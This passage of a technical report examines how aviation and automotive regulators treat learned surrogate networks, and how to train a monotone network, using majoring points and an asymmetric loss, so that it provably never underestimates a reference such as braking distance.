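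Suppose the physics model can understate the real stopping distance by up to 5 m. A network whose output is never below the model's can still understate the real distance by up to 5 m. If the engineers can justify the 5 m limit, they can add 5 m to the network's output so that it never understates the real distance. The proof about the network is only as useful as the evidence for that limit, which has to come from measurements on real aircraft.

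EASA also asks that a surrogate's accuracy match the credibility of the physics model, unless the applicant compensates for the difference. Compensation is a natural option for a one-sided surrogate because its errors are deliberate and on the safe side. EASA warns that sharp jumps in the reference can make it hard to build a good surrogate. They are a particular problem for a surrogate designed to overestimate, because a network that changes gradually has to start rising before the jump and so overestimates heavily just before it.

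### Proposed Issue 03 and the route into law

In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for ten weeks of comments, ending on 12 August. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people and systems that work with people who keep full oversight. The new issue adds "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. A typical surrogate learns from examples of the reference function's output, so Issue 02 already covered the way it learns. The bigger change for a surrogate is that its output might now feed a system with no pilot to question it.

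Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper is guidance, not a rule. On publishing it, EASA said that a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, would turn the guidance into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance, adapted to each part of aviation. The task's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone airspace, among others.

The task's first proposal is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, along with means of compliance and guidance. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that the proposal covers data-driven systems, which include trained networks.

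EASA wrote the proposal in response to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. The Act applies those requirements to certified aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it makes aviation rules about AI in safety components. An applicant with a braking surrogate would therefore meet the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and robustness through EASA's rules.

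Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply this general framework to each aviation domain. EASA (2026) presented a paper on its approach at a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. The paper's summary lists NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 but no second proposal.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

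The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, starts from the existing rules, which require that equipment perform its intended function and that its failures have acceptable effects. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for "learned AI", which does not change in service. It thinks "learning AI", which continues to adapt, may need new regulations, and it gives such systems lower priority.

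Much like EASA, the FAA sees the lack of traceability from requirements to weights as the main difficulty. It separates showing that the trained model, which it describes as "just a mathematical function", does what it should from implementing that function in software or hardware, which it regards as entirely traditional work. This division suits a surrogate well because the developer has another function to compare it with. The first of three uses the FAA wants to study is AI as an efficient way to solve equations that are too slow or difficult to solve in real time, which in effect describes a surrogate.

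FAA officials and the applicant agree on how to show compliance in an issue paper for each project. The roadmap contains no standard list of properties that applicants must demonstrate, such as precision, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to inputs or completeness of data. The FAA argues that a single guideline requiring one type of evidence for every application might not be feasible or appropriate. It planned to draft a policy memo by the end of 2024 with considerations for starting these discussions. Position papers on particular uses were to follow in early 2026, once several projects had produced stable answers. Formal advisory circulars would come after that, but the roadmap gives no date for them.

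The FAA's approach lets an applicant propose a proof for one surrogate without waiting for general rules on proofs. But the next applicant may not know what the FAA accepted, and the FAA admits that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market. EASA's published objectives are easier to plan for, but some of them suit surrogates poorly. For example, an applicant whose proof covers every input in the domain must still produce a generalisation bound.

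The FAA is also studying run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a component and switches to a backup if something goes wrong. The agency asks why a designer would keep the backup in reserve if it is guaranteed to be safe. For the braking car's surrogate, the constant answer of 90 m is safe but useless for everyday driving, so it makes sense to use it only when the network leaves its domain.

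### Recommended Cruise Level

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe Recommended Cruise Level, a surrogate network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruise altitude. It only advises the pilot, so it is at DAL D, where the certification demands are modest.

The network would belong to EASA's Level 1, which covers systems that assist a human who makes and carries out the decisions. It matches the first of the FAA's three uses, a fast substitute for a slow calculation. Either authority could compare the network's recommendations with those of the original algorithm over the approved range of conditions.

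Requiring the network to overestimate the flight level would not improve safety here, because a level that is too high is no safer than one that is too low. Either error usually burns extra fuel. A better requirement would limit the effects of a wrong recommendation, for instance by capping the extra fuel burned compared with the level the original algorithm would have chosen. The network could then differ from the algorithm without harm where several levels are almost equally efficient.

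Equipment that contains the network must still be certified, either on its own or as part of an aircraft, because the DAL D classification is not an approval. The FAA's roadmap does not mention the network or record the approval of any equipment containing a similar one. The case for DAL D depends on the pilot's decision, so it would need to be reassessed if a later version of the network sent its recommendation straight to the autopilot.

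### The joint industry standard

Aviation authorities often accept standards that they help industry committees write. For machine learning, the committees are Working Group 114 of EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics, and G-34 of SAE International, its American partner. They are writing a single standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first edition is to cover only supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that do not change after training, in functions no more critical than DAL C. Most learned surrogates would meet the conditions on supervised learning and on not changing after training.

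The standard's target publication date has slipped from June to the end of December 2026. Both authorities have left gaps for the standard to fill. EASA expects to complete its means of compliance partly by using the committees' work, and the FAA intends to use such standards where they suit its rules.

One FAA concern is that the standard puts more weight on the development process than on the finished artefact. This is a serious objection for surrogates, because a team can document its data, review its training and control every version, and still produce a network that underestimates at half of all speeds. However, evidence about the finished network does little to show whether the team chose the right reference function or domain. The FAA's roadmap also proposes a separate industry standard for validating algorithms as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs, where that is adequate.

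### Limits by assurance level

None of these routes yet leads to the most critical functions.

| Route | DAL A or B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, supervised learning | Not at first | Yes | Yes |
| EASA, unsupervised learning | Not at first | Not at first | Yes |
| FAA | Later, with experience | Later, with experience | Suggested starting point |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first edition | Outside its scope | Yes | Yes |

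EASA says it set its limit because there is little operating experience and there are no accepted methods for meeting the hardest objectives, and it plans to revisit the limit. The FAA sets no fixed limit but wants to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects. In 2024, it thought the authorities might have common methods for highly critical learned systems between 2027 and 2029.

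The FAA also considers the type of aircraft. It says level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control, whereas the same failure on an airliner would require a far higher level. A developer could therefore gain experience with a safety-relevant surrogate on drones well before anyone would accept it on a passenger aircraft.

If an underestimate by the braking-distance network can send an airliner off the runway at speed, the network belongs at level B or A. Under these limits, EASA would not initially accept it at either level, even with a perfect proof. A bound at every point is therefore most valuable for the functions that EASA is not yet ready to approve.

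In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level because an independent component protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this reduction for the parts of a machine learning constituent. To justify a lower level, an applicant would have to show that the underestimate does less harm. If crews keep 50 m of runway in reserve, a proof that the network never underestimates by more than 50 m could support a less severe classification, and the applicant might then reach level C.

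### How close the texts come to over-approximation

EASA comes closest to asking for an overestimate in its guidance on safety assessment. When an applicant needs a numerical failure probability, the performance figures should give a "conservative estimation" of it. The estimate of the probability must be conservative, not the network's output. If tests suggest that a network underestimates in 4 of 10,000 landings, a conservative applicant might report 6 in 10,000, but the network would still underestimate just as often.

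On the input side, the FAA's wording comes closest to requiring O ⊆ D. It says that the developer of a learned system must consider the range of operating conditions the system will encounter throughout its life, but "consider" leaves open what the developer must do about a condition outside the analysed set. Where EASA allows an ODD wider than the operational domain, it cites better performance, not safety, as the reason.

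Ducoffe's statement that authorities require applicants to over-approximate the operational domain is therefore stronger than what these documents require. Over-approximating is still sound engineering when the applicant's system has no monitor to detect conditions outside the analysed domain.

Because no fixed rule sets the requirement, the applicant also chooses what form it takes. A braking-distance requirement could limit how often the component underestimates the distance, limit by how much, or forbid underestimates. The applicant has to justify the choice with the hazard assessment.

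## What do automotive rules ask of a learned component?

Carmakers must comply with laws to sell a vehicle, and voluntary standards describe how to engineer it. The laws on automated driving mostly concern the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and the manufacturer has to explain how its parts, such as a braking-distance network, together make it safe. Most of the detailed advice on learned components is in the standards.

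The main laws stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, with a driver who can take over | In force; extended to 130 km/h in January 2023 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in set areas, on set routes and in car parks | In force; amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in general | Passed a vote in June 2026; not yet in force |
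| UN Global Technical Regulation | Automated driving systems in general | Passed a vote in June 2026; binding only where a country writes it into its own law |
| US federal safety standards | New vehicles of all kinds | In force; manufacturers certify their own vehicles |

### Lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

A car with automated lane keeping steers, accelerates and brakes by itself until it prompts the driver to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows this only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Within those limits, the manufacturer defines the ODD, including the speeds and the weather. The manufacturer also has to list every input to the system, with its working range and its effect on the car. An engineer could build the domain D of a braking surrogate from those ranges, but separate ranges do not show which speeds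 occur under which road conditions.

The system must be free of unreasonable risk, which means no riskier than a competent and careful human driver. To show this, the manufacturer submits a description of its safety measures, a hazard analysis and its test results. The authority audits the company's safety management, spot-checks selected hazards, and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance in some other way for conditions that those tests leave out. A proof about a surrogate could be part of that demonstration, but it would not replace the tests.

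One requirement in Regulation 157 has the same form as g(x) ≥ f(x). At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must keep at least a distance of

d = v·t

behind the vehicle in front. For passenger cars, the time gap t rises from 1 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 m. A network that calculated this distance would have to give 26.7 m or more at 60 km/h, and the same would hold at every lower speed. If another vehicle cuts in, the car may fall short for a while, but it then has to restore the gap without braking harshly. Above 60 km/h, it has to follow the national rules on following distance.

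The regulation also limits which collisions the car has to avoid. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in and keeps a steady speed, after at least 0.72 s in which its sideways movement was visible. The car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is longer than

v_rel/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v_rel is the difference between their speeds in m/s. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. With a difference of 12 m/s, the limit is 1.35 s, or a gap of 16.2 m. If the vehicle cuts in closer than that, the United Nations accepts that the car may be unable to avoid a collision, but the car must still keep trying to reduce the risk.

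### Driverless vehicles in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive without supervision, such as shuttles in a set area or cars that park themselves. The manufacturer sets the operational design domain (ODD), and the vehicle has to recognise the ODD's boundaries, anticipate when it is about to leave, and stop safely at the boundary. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog and light. But a vehicle that detects rain can still miss the water left on the road afterwards.

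Approval again combines documents, spot checks, tests and an audit. The manufacturer's safety management system needs a certificate, which lasts at most three years. Simulation can support the application, but the authority must also carry out or witness physical tests.

The European Commission's regulation comes close to demanding a guarantee over the whole domain. Its pass and fail criteria are meant to apply to all safety-relevant combinations of conditions in the approved operating range, including those not tested. For any untested condition that may occur in the ODD, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that "the vehicle is safely controlled". But the regulation does not explicitly require a proof, and it allows authorities to judge test results by their coverage of the relevant conditions.

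The regulation also suggests an overall risk target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for cars, buses and lorries. Manufacturers may choose another measure if they can justify it. By the 3/n rule, supporting that target with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a fatal accident. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years.

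That fleet size is also a legal limit. Under the EU's small-series scheme, carmakers can register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the limit for automated valet parking first, and adds stricter rules for it. A self-parking car may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in, crossing or cutting into its path.

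At 30 km/h, the braking car from the earlier sections needs 6.9 m to stop. If a surrogate predicted 5.9 m, the car could hit a pedestrian and break this rule. The car also has to limit its speed, however good the surrogate is. Where a child could step out from behind a pillar 3 m ahead, the car has to drive below 20 km/h to stop in time, even if it brakes instantly.

### The new UN regulations

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the new rules on 24 June 2026. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that they would take effect in January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft of one of these rules, Regulation 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the countries object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the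 end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

Regulation 185 follows the type-approval system. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is also for countries with other systems, including the United States. Those countries may then write it into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains.

Both drafts depend heavily on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the World Forum, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A carmaker therefore has more freedom to choose its evidence than under Regulation 157,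 but it also has more to justify.

Part of that justification concerns the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how its chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which methods, measures and targets it used to decide what is reasonable. Assessors then consider the simulations, track tests and road tests together.

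Reasonable coverage is a weaker requirement than a bound at every point. Testing the braking car at every whole number of metres per second from 0 to 30 covers the speed range fairly evenly, but would miss an unsafe band between 14.3 and 14.6 m/s. The manufacturer could include a proof over the whole range in its safety case, along with tests of the sensors and brakes, since the proof would not cover those parts.

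### What the laws say about learning

Regulation 157 and the EU regulation both require manufacturers to document the data processing if they use algorithms that keep learning in service. That provision doesn't cover a surrogate with fixed weights, but the manufacturer still has to identify its design methods and tools and show how it arrived at the system's logic. This is awkward for a network whose individual weights have no stated purpose.

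*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), by the European car suppliers' association CLEPA, describes the new UN framework as technology-neutral. The framework's text does address AI, however. In December 2025, *ADS* (2025), by CLEPA and the international carmakers' association OICA, proposed clarifying the draft Global Technical Regulation's statement on the use of AI.

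The World Forum has also worked on AI separately. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that a software update to an AI function not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. A more recent UN document, as summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, treats any retrained system as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. This approach suits a proved surrogate because its proof covers only one set of weights.

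Authorities may not yet know how to assess such evidence. According to a proposal for a UN working group on AI, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing the development of AI functions. A carmaker might therefore have to explain to its assessor what a proof about a network means before getting credit for it.

### Self-certification in the United States

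American carmakers certify their own vehicles, without prior approval, against federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. Those standards do not require the maker of an automated vehicle to define an ODD, write a safety case or submit to an audit of its safety management. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits to test and operate driverless cars on its roads.

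The UN rules could change this. The *Notice and Request for Comment* from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, invited comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation, including how the US position might relate to future domestic action. An outline that NHTSA (2026) submitted to the UN drafting group in October lists the safety case and methods of verification among its possible chapters. Until the agency writes such requirements into US rules, a proof that a surrogate never underestimates is mainly useful within the company and as a defence if NHTSA investigates a crash or somebody sues.

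### Faults and insufficient performance

Under the EU regulation, assessors should be competent in ISO 26262 and in an early edition of ISO 21448. Both are voluntary standards, and they cover different causes of harm.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Suppose a memory fault in the braking car changes the weight in the term 2·max(0, v − 10) from 2 to 1. At 30 m/s, the network then gives 70 m instead of 90 m. A proof about the original weights doesn't apply to the changed network, so the engineers need something like error-correcting memory. For the most critical functions, rated ASIL D, the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

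The standard also covers design and programming mistakes, which it controls through disciplined development, much as aviation does. Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards, assign each an ASIL, and check that the software meets them. This works well for the program that runs the network, but less well for the network's weights.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough. Typical examples are a camera dazzled by the sun and a network with intact weights whose estimates are too low in a narrow band of speeds. The standard requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, and show that unknown ones are unlikely enough. A proof that g ≥ f on D helps with unknown scenarios inside D, but not with an unexpected condition outside it, such as oil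 on the road.

The standard that covers a particular underestimate depends partly on what the engineers required of the network. If they required it never to underestimate, an underestimate violates the design intent and looks like a malfunction. If they required only a mean error below 1 m, the same network may meet its specification and still be dangerous, which is a matter for ISO 21448. A developer can't avoid the problem by choosing one standard, since both aim at the absence of unreasonable risk.

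### ISO/PAS 8800 and its evidence

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI in road vehicles. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It asks the developer to build an assurance argument for the AI system from several kinds of evidence:

- **Requirements:** the safety requirements for the AI system, derived from those of the vehicle and tied to its operating conditions.
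- **Data:** evidence that the data are complete, representative and accurate enough for the task, and that the test data are independent of the training data.
- **Design:** reasons for the choice of model and for protective measures around it, such as monitors and backups.
- **Verification and validation:** results for the model, and for the larger system that contains it.
- **Safety analysis:** the possible causes of wrong outputs, and their effects on the vehicle.
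- **Tools and operation:** confidence in the software used for training, and plans for monitoring the system and correcting problems after release.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set one pass mark for all AI systems. The developer of a braking surrogate could choose "the output is never below the reference for any speed from 0 to 30 m/s" as a requirement and offer a proof as verification evidence. Training data quality would then matter less to safety, but the developer would still need data from real cars to check the reference function.

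### A conservative following distance

Carmakers also use one-sided bounds outside neural networks. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns rules of careful driving into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

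d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a while it responds and then brakes at b or harder. It also assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B. Each assumption is on the pessimistic side, so the distance is long enough for any milder case.

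Take two cars at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response, the rear car covers 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/10 = 96.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16 = 56.25 m, so the safe distance is

15.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 m.

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s², its braking distance grows to 120.1 m and the safe distance to 79.1 m. If the engineers overestimate its braking and the car keeps only 55.1 m, then braking at 4 m/s² it would hit the stopped front car at nearly 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

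At 60 km/h, the same RSS calculation gives a safe following distance of 22.4 m if the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² and 30.2 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². The legal minimum in UN Regulation 157 is 26.7 m, which is enough under RSS if the rear car brakes at 4.4 m/s² or harder and the other assumptions are unchanged.

A learned surrogate inside this formula must overestimate the rear car's braking distance, which is added, and underestimate the front car's, which is subtracted. The rear car also speeds up during the response, so a network proved only up to 30 m/s would receive an input of 31 m/s. At that speed, the original hand-made network would give 95 m, which is 1.1 m too short.

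### Reasonably foreseeable, or worst possible?

The value of B is an assumption about how hard the front car can brake. If it can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises from 55.1 m to 66.4 m. If it hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the rear car needs 111.4 m. A developer has to decide which of these cases to plan for.

Under IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, safety models should rest on the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. For common driving situations, the standard lists the quantities that a model must include assumptions about, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake, but it does not fix their values. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard, one with B = 8 and the other with B = 10, and keep distances that differ by 11 m.

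Defenders of this approach argue that planning for the worst possible behaviour would make driving impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors give the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles in the middle lane of a motorway. If one swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go, so no driving policy can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. They aim for a car that never causes one, and they want society to settle the assumptions openly. Very long gaps are also impractical, because other drivers move into them and the car must drop back again.

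Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine how slopes, road grip and braking affect the RSS distance. They find that allowing for the worst case can make a car much less able to move through traffic, and that in some situations safety can't be guaranteed. Conditions may also change while the car is braking. They propose dividing the ODD into many small domains, each with its own assumptions. In their example, a car could keep a distance of 55.1 m on dry roads and 79.1 m on wet ones, instead of 79.1 m everywhere, but it would have to recognise wet roads reliably.

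They also extend the formula, because the original compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose the front vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s on a slippery patch and can brake at no more than 3 m/s². The rear vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of 4.6 m, but the vehicles need 18.6 m to avoid colliding while both are still moving. A surrogate proved never to fall below the original formula could still give an unsafe distance here.

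The case for foreseeable assumptions is convincing as long as developers publish them and check them against real traffic. The theorem behind the safe distance guarantees no collision only when those assumptions hold. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model assumed 8, a rear car that kept exactly 55.1 m hits it at about 38 km/h. Only data on drivers and brakes can show how often that happens.

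### Compared with aviation

Car and aviation authorities differ most in what they examine. EASA sets numbered objectives for the network itself, covering its data, generalisation and stability. European car authorities look mainly at the vehicle and its manufacturer, and rely on spot checks. Most of the questions EASA asks about a network appear for cars in ISO/PAS 8800, which is voluntary. In the United States, a carmaker answers these questions only if it chooses to or if something goes wrong.

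Car rules are also more permissive about critical functions. Neither Regulation 157 nor the EU regulation has a limit like EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B, and driverless taxis already use neural networks to detect pedestrians. As a result, carmakers have gained experience with learned components in dangerous situations much sooner than aircraft makers, but before there was as much agreement on what evidence is enough.

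Neither aviation nor automotive authorities expect a proof over the whole operational domain. Nobody could provide one for a car's camera networks, because they have no reference function to be checked against. A proof is more realistic for a small numerical component, such as a braking surrogate or a safe-distance check that can overrule a learned driving system, though either component would still depend on accurate sensor readings.

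## How can a network be trained so that it never underestimates?

Gauffriau and colleagues assume that the reference never decreases when one of its inputs grows, and they build a network with the same property. They can then prove that the network never underestimates anywhere in the domain by checking a finite list of points.

Braking distance suits this assumption. If an input shortens the distance, as a stronger headwind does, the engineers can reverse its sign.

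### Majoring points

The braking car needs f(v) = v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. Between 29 and 30 m/s, the longest stopping distance is 90 m, at 30 m/s. A network whose output never decreases as speed increases gives its lowest answer in this range at 29 m/s. If that answer is at least 90 m, the network does not underestimate the stopping distance at any speed in the range.

The same argument works with several inputs. Engineers cover the domain D with boxes. Each box has a lowest corner y, where every input takes its smallest value in the box, and a highest corner y′, where every input takes its largest. The engineers run the reference at y′ and require the network's output at y to be at least that value.

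Gauffriau and colleagues call such targets majoring points. By their definition, the pairs (a₁, b₁), …, (aₘ, bₘ) are majoring points for f if every non-decreasing function g with

g(aᵢ) ≥ bᵢ for all i

also satisfies g(x) ≥ f(x) for all x in D. The boxes provide such pairs, with aᵢ = yᵢ and bᵢ = f(yᵢ′). To see why, take any x in D and a box i that contains it. Then

g(x) ≥ g(yᵢ) ≥ f(yᵢ′) ≥ f_C(x) ≥ f(x).

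The first step holds because g is non-decreasing and no input of x is below its value at the lowest corner. The second step is the condition the engineers check. f_C(x) is the smallest highest-corner value among all the boxes that contain x, so it cannot exceed the value for box i. The last step holds because f is non-decreasing and no input of x is above its value at the highest corner.

The proof does not depend on how the engineers trained the network, and it holds even if f has jumps. The paper's boxes leave out their upper edges, so a box from 29 to 30 m/s does not contain 30 m/s. To cover that speed, the engineers can add another box or include the upper edges, since the proof also works with the edges included.

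### Boxes for the braking car

With boxes 1 m/s wide, the car needs 30 of them. At 29 m/s the network must give at least 90 m, where f is 84.1 m, so the margin is 5.9 m. In general, a box of width h that starts at speed v has a margin of

(2vh + h²)/10

at its lowest corner. The margin is only 0.1 m for the slowest box, because f is nearly flat there. With 300 boxes, each 0.1 m/s wide, it is below 0.6 m everywhere.

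The hand-made network from the first section fails this check. At 29 m/s it gives 85 m instead of the required 90 m, although it never underestimates f. Narrower boxes alone don't make it pass, because the network equals f at 10 m/s, where the check requires the distance for a slightly higher speed. Raising every output by 5 m makes the network pass with 30 boxes, and 0.5 m is enough with 300. Any network that passes the check is safe, but a safe network can also fail it.

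Gauffriau and colleagues also describe an algorithm that adapts the boxes to the reference. It starts with a single box and repeatedly halves any box in which f rises by more than a chosen tolerance, until the box reaches a minimum size. For the braking car and a tolerance of 6 m, this produces 20 boxes instead of 30. The first covers all speeds from 0 to 7.5 m/s, and the narrowest, at high speed, are just under 1 m/s wide. In the paper's two-input example, a regular grid had 22,500 points, and the adaptive method produced 14,898 or 3,315, depending on the tolerance.

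When engineers have only a fixed table of results and cannot run the reference again, they can use the smallest value recorded at any point that is at least as high in every input. If the table covers only 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s, the safe value for 21 m/s is the 90 m recorded at 30 m/s, which is more than twice the true distance. The table must also include the most demanding combination of inputs, or some conditions will have no recorded point above them.

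All of this relies on the reference being non-decreasing. Suppose a numerical glitch makes a braking simulation return 90.5 m at 29.5 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. A network that gives 90 m from 29 to 30 m/s passes the check but underestimates the simulation by half a metre at 29.5 m/s. Engineers can look for such glitches by running the simulation at many points, but to rule them out they have to analyse its equations and code.

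### Networks that never decrease

A network's output cannot fall when an input rises if none of its weights is negative and its activation functions, such as max(0, ·), never decrease. Each layer then preserves the order of its inputs. The constants added between layers can have either sign. During training, Gauffriau and colleagues set any negative weight to zero.

Some developers instead penalize the network during training whenever its output falls as an input grows. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that such penalties usually apply only at the training examples, so they do not guarantee that the network is monotone elsewhere. A penalty is therefore not enough for the first step of the proof, which relies on monotonicity throughout every box.

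A network that combines the popular rectified linear unit, max(0, ·), with non-negative weights is always convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. This suits v²/10, which is also convex, but not the highest speed from which the car can stop within s metres, √(10s), which rises steeply and then levels off. It is safer to underestimate this speed. At 22.5 m, a quarter of the way from 0 to 90 m, the true value is 15 m/s, but a convex network that never overestimates can give at most 7.5 m/s, because its graph cannot rise above the straight line between its values at the two ends.

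Gauffriau and colleagues avoid this by using tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off on both sides. They cite a theorem that networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous non-decreasing function, provided they have as many hidden layers as inputs. The theorem's proof uses a step function, which a steep tanh resembles. Sartor and colleagues point out that S-shaped functions can make training slow, because their slope is nearly zero where they level off.

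They also prove that three hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs if the activation functions level off on alternating sides. Rectified linear units also work if all the weights are negative or zero. Each layer then reverses the order of its inputs, so an even number of layers preserves it. The negative weights also flip the activation functions of some units, so the network can represent curves that level off.

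Other monotone designs could replace the tanh network in the proof, which only needs g to be non-decreasing. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) describes an older one, the min-max network, which takes the minimum of several maxima of weighted sums. It is hard to train because nearly every example adjusts only the branch that determined the output. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) puts a small monotone network after each maximum before taking the minimum, and proves that this design can approximate a broad class of monotone functions. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) still uses non-negative weights, in networks that act as safety certificates for systems with several connected parts.

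### Training and the final check

Gauffriau and colleagues train the network on the majoring points, so its target at 29 m/s is 90 m and not 84.1 m. With the ordinary squared error, it would still miss many targets slightly on the low side. They therefore use an asymmetric loss. If t is the output minus the target, the loss is

α⁺(t − β)² when t ≥ β, and α⁻|t − β|ᵖ when t < β.

The offset β trains the network to output slightly more than the target, and a large α⁻ penalizes low answers heavily. With β = 0.5 m, α⁺ = 1, α⁻ = 100 and p = 2, an answer of 91 m at 29 m/s gives a loss of 0.25, and an answer of 89.5 m gives a loss of 100.

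The paper proves that the best possible weights meet every target if the network is large enough and its tanh functions are steep enough. It cannot specify the required size or steepness in advance, and training may not find the best weights. The guarantee therefore comes from a final check that g(aᵢ) ≥ bᵢ at every majoring point. This check takes little computation because the engineers have already computed the reference values and only need to run the small network once per point.

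If the network fails, the paper's remedy is to enlarge it and train again. A simpler repair is to increase the constant in the last layer by the worst shortfall at any majoring point, for example 0.2 m. The network is still non-decreasing, and it now passes at every point.

### The cost of more inputs

Ten boxes along each of six inputs make a million boxes in total, as in EASA's check for complete data. Here each box is also a majoring point and needs its own run of the reference. Halving the width of the boxes in every input multiplies their number by 2⁶ = 64 but only roughly halves the margins. The adaptive algorithm needs fewer boxes where the reference is flat, but in the worst case their number grows as fast as in a regular grid.

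A wide box can also force the network's output above the targets of narrow boxes. Suppose the inputs are speed and load, and one wide box covers low speeds with every load. The network must output at least the fully loaded distance at that box's lowest corner. Because its output never decreases as speed or load increases, it must also give at least this distance for a lightly loaded vehicle at higher speeds, even if narrow boxes there have lower targets.

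### The aircraft experiment

Gauffriau and colleagues tried the method on a slow industrial simulation of a physical phenomenon in an aircraft. The simulation has six inputs and one output, which never decreases as the inputs increase. They ran it at 150,000 points on a grid, or about seven values per input. All their networks had four layers of 64 neurons, and they tested them on 75,000 random points from the domain.

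| Network | Root mean square error | Tests with an overestimate | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Plain, with targets raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Majoring points on the grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Adaptive majoring points from fixed data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The guaranteed network's error is 94 times that of the plain one. Most of the increase comes from the boxes. At the boxes' lowest corners, the targets averaged 262.7 above the reference, so even a network that met every target exactly would have been far too high. Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application, but they do not give the output's unit or range, so it is hard to judge how often the aircraft would needlessly hold back the action that depends on that output.

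The network with raised targets had almost the same error and never underestimated in the tests. By the 3/n rule, it probably underestimates on fewer than 4 in 100,000 such random inputs. The proof covers every input in the domain, and obtaining it raised the error by only 2%, so it was worthwhile at this level of accuracy.

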